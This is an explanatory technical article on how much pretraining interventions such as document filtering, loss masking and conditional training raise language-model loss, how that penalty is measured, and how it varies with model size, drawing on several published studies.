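# The language-modeling loss penalty of filtered and conditionally pretrained models across scale

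## What is the loss penalty, and how is it measured?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers build one mainly through pretraining, a long first stage in which the program processes billions or trillions of words, mostly from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next piece better. Web text contains insults, private data and instructions for doing harm, and a model that learns to predict such text can also produce it. Developers usually address this after pretraining, by training the model to refuse or to stay polite. They can also change pretraining itself by removing the unwanted text, leaving it in without training on it, or labeling it.

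Any of these changes can make the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The loss penalty is the loss of a model trained with the intervention minus the loss of a standard model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens and evaluated on the same test text. The published comparisons cover models from tens of millions to about 8 billion parameters, well below the largest commercial systems, so the trend with scale matters more than any single value. That trend would help predict whether the penalty is close to zero or at its highest for the largest models, which carry the most risk.

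### Loss and perplexity

Models handle text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 to 100,000 entries or more. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and pretraining shifts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher one. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write the standard objective as the log-probability of the training documents, summed token by token. Flip the sign, average over the tokens, and the result is the cross-entropy loss:

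$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the text, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to $x_i$ given the preceding tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and a lower loss is better.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91, and the loss is the average, 2.07 nats. Nearly half of the total comes from the token with probability 0.02. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here $e^{2.07} \approx 7.9$, which is about the perplexity of a model that spreads its probability evenly over eight tokens. Spreading it evenly over 100,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.5 nats. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025)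 reports a perplexity of about 13 on web text for its standard 1.6-billion-parameter model, or a loss of roughly 2.56 nats.

Loss per token depends on how the vocabulary splits up the text. Long tokens are harder to predict than short ones, so equally good models with different vocabularies get different losses per token. Penalties are therefore safer to compare across studies than raw losses, though still only roughly. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by reporting bits per byte of text instead.

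Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, not on its rank among the alternatives. A correct token with probability 0.4 adds the same loss whether it was the model's top guess or came second to a wrong token at 0.5, but a model that always picks its top guess would be right only in the first case. Perplexity and benchmark scores can disagree for other reasons too, so a loss penalty and a drop in test scores need to be tracked separately.

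### One document under each intervention

Suppose the training data include this document:

> The bus was late again this morning. The driver is a useless idiot. We still reached the station before nine.

In standard pretraining, the model computes a loss on every token, including those in insults and other text the developer may not want it to learn from. Interventions aimed at such text usually start with a classifier, a smaller program that scores text for unwanted content, and differ in what they do with the text after scoring it.

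| Method | What the model reads | Where it computes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | the whole document | every sentence |
| Document filtering | nothing | nowhere |
| Loss masking | the whole document | the bus and station sentences |
| Token removal | the bus sentence, a run of placeholders, the station sentence | the bus and station sentences |
| Conditional training | the label "good", the bus sentence, the label "bad", the insult, the label "good", the station sentence | every sentence |

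To filter documents, Korbak and colleagues score each sentence for toxicity, average the scores over the document, and drop the document if the average is too high. Suppose a document has three sentences, one of them an insult, with scores of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.01. The average is 0.32, so the filter would probably drop the document, including its two harmless sentences. If the same insult appears in a document of thirty sentences and the others all score 0.01, the average is 0.04 and the insult may well get through.

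Loss masking is more selective. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) applies it to single tokens to keep out medical knowledge. A similar classifier for insults might mask only "useless idiot". The model still has the insult as context when it predicts the sentence about the station, so the text stays coherent. However, Rathi and Radford note that the model may form some internal representation of the masked tokens by reading them. Token removal prevents this by replacing each unwanted token with a placeholder, but the model then loses context. The word "still" in the example's last sentence, for instance, has less to refer to.

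Conditional training keeps all the training data. Korbak and colleagues put a control token, "good" or "bad", before each sentence, so the model still learns what insults look like, but as text that follows "bad". When the model is used, the developer starts its output with "good". Metadata conditioning is a variant in which the label is a fact about the document. Gao and colleagues use the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, and compute no loss on the label itself. They end with a cooldown, training on text without labels for the last 10% of training.

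### Parameters, tokens and compute

"Scale" means two things in this literature. A model can have more parameters or it can train on more tokens, and nothing forces the two to grow together. A formula from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) lists among the standard ones, keeps them apart:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to a set of training runs. Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly $6ND$. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many, and the combination with the lowest loss is compute-optimal. *Deriving Scaling Laws for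 OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) defines compute-optimal loss as the minimum over parameters and tokens at a given compute.

Experiments on pretraining interventions scale models in different ways. Rathi and Radford train compute-optimal models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, so parameters and training tokens rise together. Gao and colleagues train their models of 600 million, 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens each, but their 8-billion-parameter model on only 80 billion. Tokens per parameter fall from about 270 to 10 across these four sizes, so a trend across them need not match a trend across compute-optimal models.

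Held and colleagues have evidence that the difference matters. They measured how much worse models predict regional varieties of English than US English. When they enlarged the model at a fixed token budget, the relative gaps shifted much as they did along the compute-optimal series. When they added tokens at a fixed model size, predictions improved for every variety, but the gaps to US English barely changed. These gaps are between test texts rather than training methods, so the result does not carry over directly to the loss penalty, but it does show that a relative gap can change with model size while barely changing with token count.

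### Nats, perplexity ratios and lost compute

The same loss penalty can look tiny or substantial depending on the measure. As an invented example, suppose a standard model trained with 10 units of compute reaches a loss of 2.50 on some test text, and a smaller one trained with 1 unit reaches 2.80. A filtered model trained with 10 units reaches 2.53.

The gap is 0.03 nats, which makes perplexity about 3% higher (12.55 against 12.18), since $e^{0.03} \approx 1.03$. For small gaps, the gap in nats is nearly equal to the fractional increase in perplexity. If a paper reports only perplexities, the natural logarithm of their ratio gives the gap in nats. The difference between two perplexities is less useful, because 0.37 points is a 3% increase near a perplexity of 12 but only about 1.2% near 30.

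The compute-equivalent penalty is a more practical measure. It is the amount of training compute a standard model could give up and still match the filtered one. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) motivates it by noting that a one-nat reduction in loss takes far less data and compute when going from 10 to 9, close to random guessing, than when going from 3 to 2.

Researchers compute the penalty by training standard models at several scales and plotting loss against compute on logarithmic axes, where the points fall close to a straight line. They then find the compute at which that line reaches the filtered model's loss. In the example, the line falls by $\ln(2.80/2.50) = 0.113$ over a tenfold rise in compute. The filtered model's log loss is $\ln(2.53/2.50) = 0.012$ above the line's lower end, about a tenth of the way back up, which corresponds to 7.8 units of compute.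 The filtered model used 10 units to reach the loss a standard model reaches with 7.8, so the penalty is 22%.

Rathi and Radford interpolate between the points in this way. Shilov and colleagues fit a power law, $L = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, where $C$ is compute, through four standard models of 34 to 254 million parameters, with a separate curve for each test text. Training fresh standard models for each study seems right, since the exponents of such curves are not universal constants, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) stresses. Shilov and colleagues report the share of compute lost, while Rathi and Radford report a slowdown factor. A share $s$ corresponds to a factor of $1/(1-s)$, so a 22% penalty is a 1.3-fold slowdown and a 95% penalty is a twentyfold one.

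The compute figure is easier to interpret than a gap in nats, but it is less robust. Because the loss curve is so flat, small errors in loss become large errors in compute. In the example, an error of 0.005 nats in the filtered model's loss moves the penalty by about 3 percentage points. On text that an intervention targets, the matching standard model can also be smaller than any the researchers trained. Rathi and Radford report a 7000-fold slowdown on medical text for their largest models under token removal. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, their 61-million and 1.8-billion-parameter models differ only about 900-fold in compute, so the 7000-fold figure seems to require extrapolating the loss curve below the smallest model. Penalties on ordinary text are much smaller, and the matching models mostly fall within the range of trained sizes.

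As models grow, the gap in nats can shrink while the compute-equivalent penalty grows, because the loss curve flattens and each hundredth of a nat takes more compute to recover.

Relative scaling laws, the method of Held and colleagues, describe how a gap changes over a whole range of compute. They assume that loss falls as a power of compute $F$, so that $E(F) = \alpha F^{-\beta}$ (here $E$ is the loss itself, not the floor in the earlier formula). They then divide the loss in the condition of interest, the treatment, by the loss in the baseline:

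$$G(F) = \frac{E_{\text{treatment}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}, \qquad \Delta\beta = \beta_{\text{baseline}} - \beta_{\text{treatment}}$$

The constant $\gamma$ captures the initial disparity. If the exponent $\Delta\beta$ is negative, the treatment improves faster and the gap narrows with scale, and if it is positive, the gap widens. Held and colleagues trained 255 models with between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs to fit such laws. In one of their series, the loss on humanities exam questions was 1.29 times the loss on science and mathematics questions at the bottom of that range and about 1.03 times at the top, so the gap narrowed. They mostly compare test texts, but in an appendix they compare training algorithms on a single test text. The same form of law can describe an intervention in pretraining, with the filtered or labelled models as the treatment.

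Rathi and Radford call their plots of equivalent compute "relative scaling laws", but the quantity in Held and colleagues' formula is a ratio of losses. In the invented example, that ratio is 2.53/2.50, or 1.012. The same result can therefore be reported as 0.03 nats, 3% in perplexity, 1.2% in loss or 22% in compute, so a reader has to check which measure a paper uses. Held and colleagues interpret the sign of $\Delta\beta$ only when it passes a significance test, and they treat the laws as empirical diagnostics that need a wide range of scales and little noise. Their formula also has no loss floor like the $E$ of Hoffmann and colleagues, so a trend fitted on small models may bend once the loss comes near such a floor.

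### Which text the test uses

A test text usually mixes the material that an intervention targets with everything else. If target text makes up a share $q$ of the test tokens, then

$$L_{\text{overall}} = (1-q)\,L_{\text{retained}} + q\,L_{\text{target}}$$

and the loss penalty splits in the same proportions. Let $q$ be 1%, and let a filter raise the loss on target text by 0.5 nats while leaving retained text untouched. Half a nat is a big change: perplexity on the target text goes up by 65%. The overall loss rises by 0.005.

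The 0.005 increase in overall loss can be misread in two ways. It may look too small for the filter to have done much, or, converted to compute on the curve from the example above, it may look like a 4% penalty on a model that predicts ordinary text exactly as well as before. If extra ordinary text replaced the filtered text and lowered the retained loss by 0.005, the two effects would cancel and the overall penalty would be zero.

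Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues, want a higher loss on target text, because they are trying to keep the model from learning medicine or biology. The unwanted penalty is the higher loss on retained text. Conditional training is a little more complicated. Its users want the model to recognise an insult, so the loss on an insult should be low after the label "bad" and high after the label "good", and a single number for target text cannot describe both.

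Retained text is not all alike, either. Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep out biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They tested on separate sets of articles and averaged over three runs. Their weak filter removed the biology articles, and their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They compared both with their own method, selective gradient masking, in which biology articles update only a small reserved set of parameters that the researchers set to zero after training. These are the compute-equivalent penalties:

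| Method | Biology (target) | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The same filter thus has a large, small or negative penalty, depending on the test text. The 7% in the middle column is a real penalty from the weak filter, which removed no medicine or chemistry articles but did remove biology that helps a model predict them. Rathi and Radford check for this kind of spillover by testing on biology papers, in addition to the medical papers they target and a general mix of physics, mathematics and philosophy.

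The negative penalties mean that a standard model would have needed 10% or 15% more compute to do as well on general topics. Shilov and colleagues attribute them to the fixed training budget, since every article the filter removed made room for more text on culture, geography and history. This is a sound explanation for at least part of the gain, but the weak filter freed only about 4% extra room, and a gain worth 10% in compute seems large for so little added text. Some of the gain may be the amplified noise described above.

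For standard models, the choice of test text matters less to the trend. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), loss on other kinds of text improved smoothly with model size, and its gap from loss on the training distribution was small and grew slowly. Interventions deliberately disrupt this regularity by changing the training mix, so loss measured on one kind of text is a poor guide to loss on another.

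### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The standard model and the modified one need the same token budget, so researchers must define which tokens count toward it. Under loss masking, the model spends compute reading tokens that it isn't trained to predict. If a classifier masks 10% of the data, a model with a budget of 100 billion tokens computes a loss on only 90 billion. Labels also use tokens, and one label for every twenty-token sentence takes up almost 5% of the budget. It is reasonable either to count masked tokens and labels or to exclude them, but that choice alone can create or hide a small penalty.

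The measured penalty for document filtering depends on what, if anything, replaces the removed documents. If nothing does, the filtered model trains on less text, and its penalty includes the effect of the smaller training budget. If fresh text of other kinds replaces them, loss on retained text may even fall. If the developer has no fresh text, the model trains on the remaining documents more than once, and it usually learns less from repeated text than from new text. Korbak and colleagues did this, discarding the documents below their threshold and making several passes over the rest until they reached the fixed budget. Their filtering penalty applies to a developer who has run out of data, and it would probably overstate the penalty for one with more text available.

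Both models also need to be trained with equal care. Korbak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method, which guards against comparing a well-tuned standard model with a badly tuned alternative. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the expense, but argue, based on a separate check, that the variation between runs should be small.

A conditionally trained model can be tested with or without the label. A label in front of the test text is a hint that the standard model does not get, and it can lower the loss without the model being any better at plain text. Leaving the label out can raise the loss, because the test text is then in a form that was absent from the model's training data. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained only on labelled text and tested without labels scored 28.8% on a benchmark of hard science questions,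 compared with 42.7% for the standard model.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) traces a similar weakness to its cause using artificial languages, in which the researchers control exactly what the label reveals. Conditioning on labels impaired the models' ability to infer the type of text from a short passage, presumably because the labels had already provided this information during training. The cooldown remedies this by ending training on unlabelled text, as used in the test.

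## What did each method cost a 124-million-parameter model?

In 2023 Korbak and colleagues trained the same small model with six objectives and compared the results on three kinds of unwanted text. The model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each run used 3.32 billion tokens, about 27 per parameter, which is compute-optimal according to the scaling laws of Hoffmann and colleagues. Each run took about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, which is tiny by commercial standards.

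The first task targets toxicity, and its training text is 1.95 million documents from the Pile, an open collection of web pages, books and other text. Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, gives each sentence a probability of being toxic. The second task uses the same kind of text but targets personal information. A program called Scrubadub counts items such as email addresses, phone numbers, and the names of people, places and organisations. The third task uses 1.5 million Python files from GitHub, and a checker counts violations of PEP8, Python's style guide.

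The three targets differ a lot in breadth. Insults make up a small part of the Pile, but names appear in most ordinary prose, so the personal-information task targets many sentences that any good language model has to predict. Part of the loss penalty on that task therefore comes from the task itself.

### The objectives

Let $x$ be a document, $x^i$ its $i$-th segment (a sentence, or a line of code), and $\pi_\theta(x)$ the probability the model assigns to the document. Standard training maximises $\log \pi_\theta(x)$. The other methods maximise objectives that also use a reward $R(x^i)$, which is the negative of the toxicity score or of the violation count per character.

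Document filtering counts a document only if the average reward of its segments, $\bar{R}(x)$, is high enough:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = \mathbb{1}\left[\bar{R}(x) > t\right] \cdot \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

The bracket equals 1 when the average exceeds the threshold $t$ and 0 when it does not.

The toxicity threshold is very strict, corresponding to an average score of 0.00078 per sentence. One sentence that scores 0.95 makes any document shorter than about 1,200 sentences fail. A document of harmless sentences that each score 0.01 would also fail.

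In conditional training, $c^i$ is the control token before segment $i$, and it is "good" when the reward is at least $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|})$$

Conditional training uses the standard objective on documents made longer by labels. In the code that Korbak and colleagues released, standard training, filtering and conditional training use the same loss function and differ only in the data. The model therefore learns to predict the labels as well as the text, whereas Gao and colleagues compute no loss on their labels.

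Korbak and colleagues told a reader that, on the toxicity task, they labeled only about the safest 5% of sentences "good", so a "bad" sentence is often harmless. The cut-off is a toxicity score of 0.00056. On the other two tasks the cut-off is zero, so they labeled every segment in which the checker finds nothing "good".

Unlikelihood training treats segments above the threshold in the standard way and, in the rest, pushes down the probability of each token:

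$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\;\sum_j \log\left(1-\pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid \text{preceding tokens})\right)$$

Here $x^i_j$ is the $j$-th token of segment $i$, and $x^{<i}$ is everything before the segment. A token to which the model gives probability 0.02 contributes $\log 0.98 = -0.02$, while one with probability 0.9 contributes $-2.3$, so the penalty is largest for tokens the model predicts confidently. In "The driver is a useless idiot", it may well fall more on "is" and "a" than on "idiot". The weight $\alpha$ was 1 for toxicity and personal information and 0.01 for Python style.

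The last two methods, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression, keep all the text but multiply its log-probability by an exponential of the reward. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the model's predicted reward from the reward.

### KL divergence from GPT-3 as a loss penalty

To measure general capability, Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples of at most 64 tokens from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. They then estimated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

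$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT3}}, \pi_\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT3}}(x_n)}{\pi_\theta(x_n)}$$

$N$ is the number of samples, and each $x_n$ is a whole sample. For the Python task, a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's code model, replaces GPT-3.

At first sight this says how closely a small model resembles GPT-3, which is not obviously a loss. But split the logarithm of the ratio into two terms:

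$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log p_{\text{GPT3}}(x_n) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log \pi_\theta(x_n)$$

The small model does not appear in the first term. Korbak and colleagues reused the same samples for every evaluation, so the first term is the same number for every model and cancels when one KL is subtracted from another. For a filtered and a standard model,

$$D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{filtered}} - D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{standard}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left[-\log \pi_{\text{filtered}}(x_n)\right] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left[-\log \pi_{\text{standard}}(x_n)\right]$$

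The right-hand side is the difference between the two models' log-losses on the same text, so the KL gap is a loss penalty measured on text generated by GPT-3.

The KL here is measured in nats per sample, not the usual nats per token. Dividing by the average sample length, which is at most 64 tokens, converts it to nats per token. A KL gap of 3.2 nats would therefore mean at least 0.05 nats per token, or a perplexity at least about 5% higher. The test set is small, at most 262,144 tokens, but some of the sampling noise cancels because every model scores the same text.

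GPT-3's samples are also unusual test text. They are short passages written from scratch, so the models always predict with little context, and the test cannot show whether a penalty differs deep inside a long document. The samples contain target text at whatever rate GPT-3 produces it. For toxicity, that rate is probably low, and most of the KL gap should come from retained text. For personal information, a model that has learned to avoid names will do badly on a test full of names, however well it predicts everything else. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the measure "favors models trained like GPT-3". They used it as a general measure because a model closer to GPT-3 is probably more capable, and they found that it was sensitive to the worst failures, such as repetitive text.

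### How the label distorts the measurement

Korbak and colleagues put a "good" token in front of each GPT-3 sample before the conditional model scores it, since that is how a developer would use the model. This raises the measured loss even for a model that has learned as much as the standard one. By Bayes' rule,

$$-\ln \pi(x \mid \text{good}) = -\ln \pi(x) + \ln \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

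Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes conditional training in the same terms, as learning the distribution of internet text given the label. With $P(\text{good}) = 0.05$, a sentence that is certain to earn the label becomes easier to predict by $\ln 20 \approx 3$ nats in total. A sentence's loss rises without limit as its chance of earning the label approaches zero. Averaged over text like the training data, the change in loss from adding the label cannot be negative, because the logarithm is concave. If, for example, half of all sentences have a 9% chance of earning "good" and the other half a 1% chance, the "good" label adds 0.51 nats to the average sentence's loss. This penalty comes from steering the model towards the safest 5% of text, not from lost knowledge, and it would fall if the threshold were looser.

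A second distortion comes from missing labels. In the Python task, Korbak and colleagues also insert "good" between the lines of each sample, but in the other two tasks only the start of the sample has a label. Every later sentence lacks the control token that nearly always precedes a sentence in training. To reduce this mismatch, they left the label off a random 1% of training sentences, which slightly improved KL with almost no loss of alignment.

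By a rough calculation, a model trained this way should give about 99% of its probability after a full stop to the control tokens and leave 1% for an ordinary word. If the test text then continues with an ordinary word, the loss on that word rises by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. Two sentence breaks in a 64-token sample would add 9.2 nats, or 0.14 per token, a large penalty unrelated to the model's ability in English. The calculation holds only if the scoring allows control tokens. The published configuration of one labelled toxicity run on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *angry_kilby*, blocks both control tokens during text generation but lists no such block for the KL measurement. So the effect may well be present, and the KL gap for conditional training on toxicity and personal information probably overstates the model's loss of ability.

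### Results on loss and on benchmarks

Conditional training cut toxicity far more than it raised loss. Of the five alternatives to standard training, it had both the lowest toxicity and the lowest KL from GPT-3. Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with Detoxify. The standard model's average toxicity score was 0.0141, and the conditional model's was 0.0011, about 13 times lower.

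Document filtering ranked first or second at reducing unwanted text on every task, and it beat conditional training on Python style. But it had the largest KL penalty of any method on personal information and Python. The two reward-weighted methods lowered capability considerably and reduced unwanted text only slightly. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but barely worked on the other tasks. Korbak and colleagues report the KL results only as plots, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of any penalty in nats per token.

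They also tested the models on GLUE, a set of text-classification tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned each model three times on each of eight GLUE tasks and averaged the scores. The ± figures are standard deviations over the three repeats.

| Training method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 ± 0.74 | 72.1 ± 0.66 |
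| Conditional training | 71.4 ± 0.60 | 72.5 ± 0.91 |
| Document filtering | 71.0 ± 0.47 | 71.4 ± 0.55 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 ± 0.39 | 72.9 ± 0.61 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 ± 0.83 | 72.7 ± 0.41 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 ± 1.57 | 70.1 ± 2.29 |

For comparison, a randomly initialised model of the same size reaches 53.4 and OpenAI's own GPT-2 small reaches 76.0.

The gaps between the first three rows are about as large as the noise. The standard deviations probably understate that noise, because Korbak and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning and so didn't measure variation between pretraining runs. Nearly half of filtering's drop on toxicity comes from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where it scored 29.9 against 33.8 for standard training. The filtered model did slightly better than standard training on two of the other seven tasks.

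Fine-tuning for GLUE replaces the part of the model that predicts the next token, so neither the "good" label nor the missing labels can affect the scores. That may explain how conditional training can match the standard model on GLUE despite being further from GPT-3. Korbak and colleagues interpret the match as evidence that a conditional model still learns from all the text, including the parts it later avoids producing. The conditional model was also slightly more accurate than the standard model on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, for both tasks. The other methods mostly reduced accuracy on LAMBADA, especially for the toxicity models.

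The pattern was reversed for Python. HumanEval is a set of programming problems. A model gets many attempts at each problem and solves it if any attempt passes the tests. The gap between standard training and the alternatives was wider on HumanEval than on the language benchmarks. Only filtering closed it, and only with 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or the two reward-weighted methods, and unlikelihood training did worst.

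Filtering had the largest loss penalty on Python but the best benchmark result among the alternatives. A likely reason is that the KL measurement uses code that Codex wrote, including its style violations. A model trained only on tidy files gives untidy lines a low probability, which raises its loss, but HumanEval checks only whether the code works. Here the loss penalty would mostly measure the change the developer wanted.

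### What filtering's penalty is made of

The penalty for filtering has at least three causes: the loss of the unwanted text, the loss of harmless text removed with it, and the repetition of what was left. In the same exchange with readers, Korbak and colleagues said that they kept the best 25% of documents and made about four passes over them to fill the token budget. But they labeled the filtered models "median" in their list of released models, which suggests that they kept half the documents and made two passes. If documents of all scores are about equally long, the filtered model was trained on between 0.8 and 1.7 billion different tokens, compared with 3.32 billion for the standard model. None of the runs replaced the discarded documents with new clean ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the missing text.

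Filtering also works on whole documents, while conditional training works on sentences, a mismatch that Korbak calls "unfortunate" in his thesis. He didn't filter single sentences because the model would then have needed changes to generate full documents. Labels worked much better on sentences than on whole documents, so some of conditional training's advantage over filtering may come from working on sentences rather than from keeping the bad text.

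Each penalty depends on the threshold as well as the method. Korbak and colleagues varied the thresholds for both methods and plotted the resulting trade-off between capability and unwanted text. They chose the final settings using misalignment scores and KL from GPT-3, the same two measures they then reported. This slightly favors both methods over standard training, which has no threshold to choose. Tuning the learning rate and batch size is less of a concern, because they chose these using the training loss, and for each task the standard, conditional and filtered models ended up with the same values.

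Filtering and conditional training both require scoring the training data for toxicity, which takes compute that the loss doesn't measure. The classifier, Detoxify, has 124 million parameters, as many as the model being trained, and must process the entire training set. The forward pass takes about a third of the $6ND$ FLOPs used in training, so scoring the data would add roughly a third to training compute. Unlike the loss penalty, this overhead has a predictable trend with scale, since the classifier need not grow with the model. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same tokens, the same classifier would add about 0.5%.

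### Does the penalty change as tokens accumulate?

Korbak and colleagues also tracked KL from GPT-3 through each training run, which is the closest the experiment comes to showing a trend with token count. They describe a trend only for unwanted text: the misalignment score kept falling through the run under both conditional training and filtering, with no clear sign of levelling off. They do not say whether the KL gaps to the standard model narrow or widen.

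Their plots use logarithmic axes, so two curves that stay the same distance apart have a constant ratio, not a constant difference. If the standard model's KL fell from 200 to 100 nats per sample during a run and the filtered model's fell from 220 to 110, the curves would look parallel even though the loss penalty had halved from 20 nats to 10.

If the filter keeps a quarter of the documents, a filtered run finishes its first pass after about 0.8 billion tokens and repeats text after that. A gap in loss that opens only after this point would suggest that repetition causes much of the penalty, while a gap present from the start would point to the missing text.

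In a separate set of runs, Korbak and colleagues took the standard model after 1.66 billion tokens, added the two control tokens to its vocabulary and continued training on labelled text. Capability dropped noticeably for about the first 100 million tokens after the switch, even though they had initialized the new tokens' embeddings near the average of the existing ones to soften the change. The drop was temporary, but these runs give little evidence about how the penalty for training with labels from the start would change with a larger training budget.

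Even a clear trend within a run would not be a scaling trend. In the *angry_kilby* configuration on Hugging Face, the learning rate rises briefly and then falls steadily until the end of training. Halfway through this schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the model usually has a higher loss than one that has completed a schedule half as long. Measuring how the loss penalty changes with the number of training tokens requires separate runs with different token budgets, but every full run in this experiment had the same budget.

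### What a single size leaves open

The experiment measures each method once per task, at one model size and one token count. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, an intervention could raise the floor $E$, the parameter term $A/N^{\alpha}$ or the token term $B/D^{\beta}$, and this experiment can't distinguish between them. A penalty from a higher floor would persist at every scale, whereas a penalty from only the other terms would shrink in nats as the model and its token budget grew. The KL gaps also can't be converted into compute-equivalent penalties, because that requires standard models at several scales and Korbak and colleagues trained only one.

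When a reader asked whether the results would change for models with billions of parameters, Korbak and colleagues said they were not sure. They thought the steady improvement with more training data "might provide weak evidence" that the approach would also scale with model size, but that improvement was in how little unwanted text the models produced, not in loss. Korbak later pointed to PaLM 2, a much larger Google model from 2023, as a case where control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data had worked well, but that result also concerns toxicity rather than loss.

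## What does removing toxic documents do to loss as models grow?

Two years before Korbak and colleagues filtered the training data of a 124-million-parameter model, other groups had filtered toxic text out of the pretraining data of models ten times as large. Their results show fairly clearly which text a filtered model predicts worse, but the effect of model size is much less clear because only one group applied the same filter to models of two sizes.

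### A 1.4-billion-parameter model under three filters

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web documents. They scored each document with the Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. They trained one model on all the documents and three others on only those scoring at most 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively.

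These thresholds are very low. Content moderators normally use 0.7 to 0.9, and only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, partly because the makers of C4 had already removed pages containing words from a list of slurs and profanities. The three filters removed 15%, 43% and 78% of the documents. Every run lasted 300,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, so the filtered models trained for as long as the standard one but on a smaller pool of text.

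The table gives losses in nats on web text from C4, split by toxicity score, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Web text scoring below 0.1 | Web text scoring 0.5 or more | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1.4 billion | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 15% removed | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 43% removed | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 78% removed | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| Standard, 417 million | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

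The mildest filter seems to offer a good tradeoff, raising the loss by 0.54 nats on toxic text and by only 0.03 on the least toxic text. Welbl and colleagues give the standard model's loss on C4 as 2.37 in one place and 2.40 in another, so 0.03 is about the smallest difference these figures can show reliably.

The strictest filter raises the loss on the least toxic text by 0.17 nats, compared with 0.02 for the middle filter. Part of this difference comes from the group's boundary at 0.1. About 57% of all documents score below 0.1 but only 22% score below 0.05, so the strictest filter removed roughly 60% of the documents in this group. The first column therefore measures loss on retained text for the middle filter, but on a mixture of retained and removed text for the strictest one.

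At every threshold, the penalty is larger on WikiText than on the least toxic web text. An encyclopedia covers wars, crimes and sex, and a classifier trained on online comments may well give web pages on those subjects a score above 0.05.

The strictest filter's model had about the same overall loss on C4 as the standard 417-million-parameter model, which is 30% of its size. If the two standard models trained for the same number of steps, the filter's penalty was equivalent to losing about 70% of the training compute. The true penalty could be higher, because a developer who could cut tokens as well as parameters might reach that loss with even less compute. Interpolating between the two standard models on WikiText gives penalties of roughly 21%, 32% and 64% for the three filters, but these estimates are crude because they rely on a line through two points.

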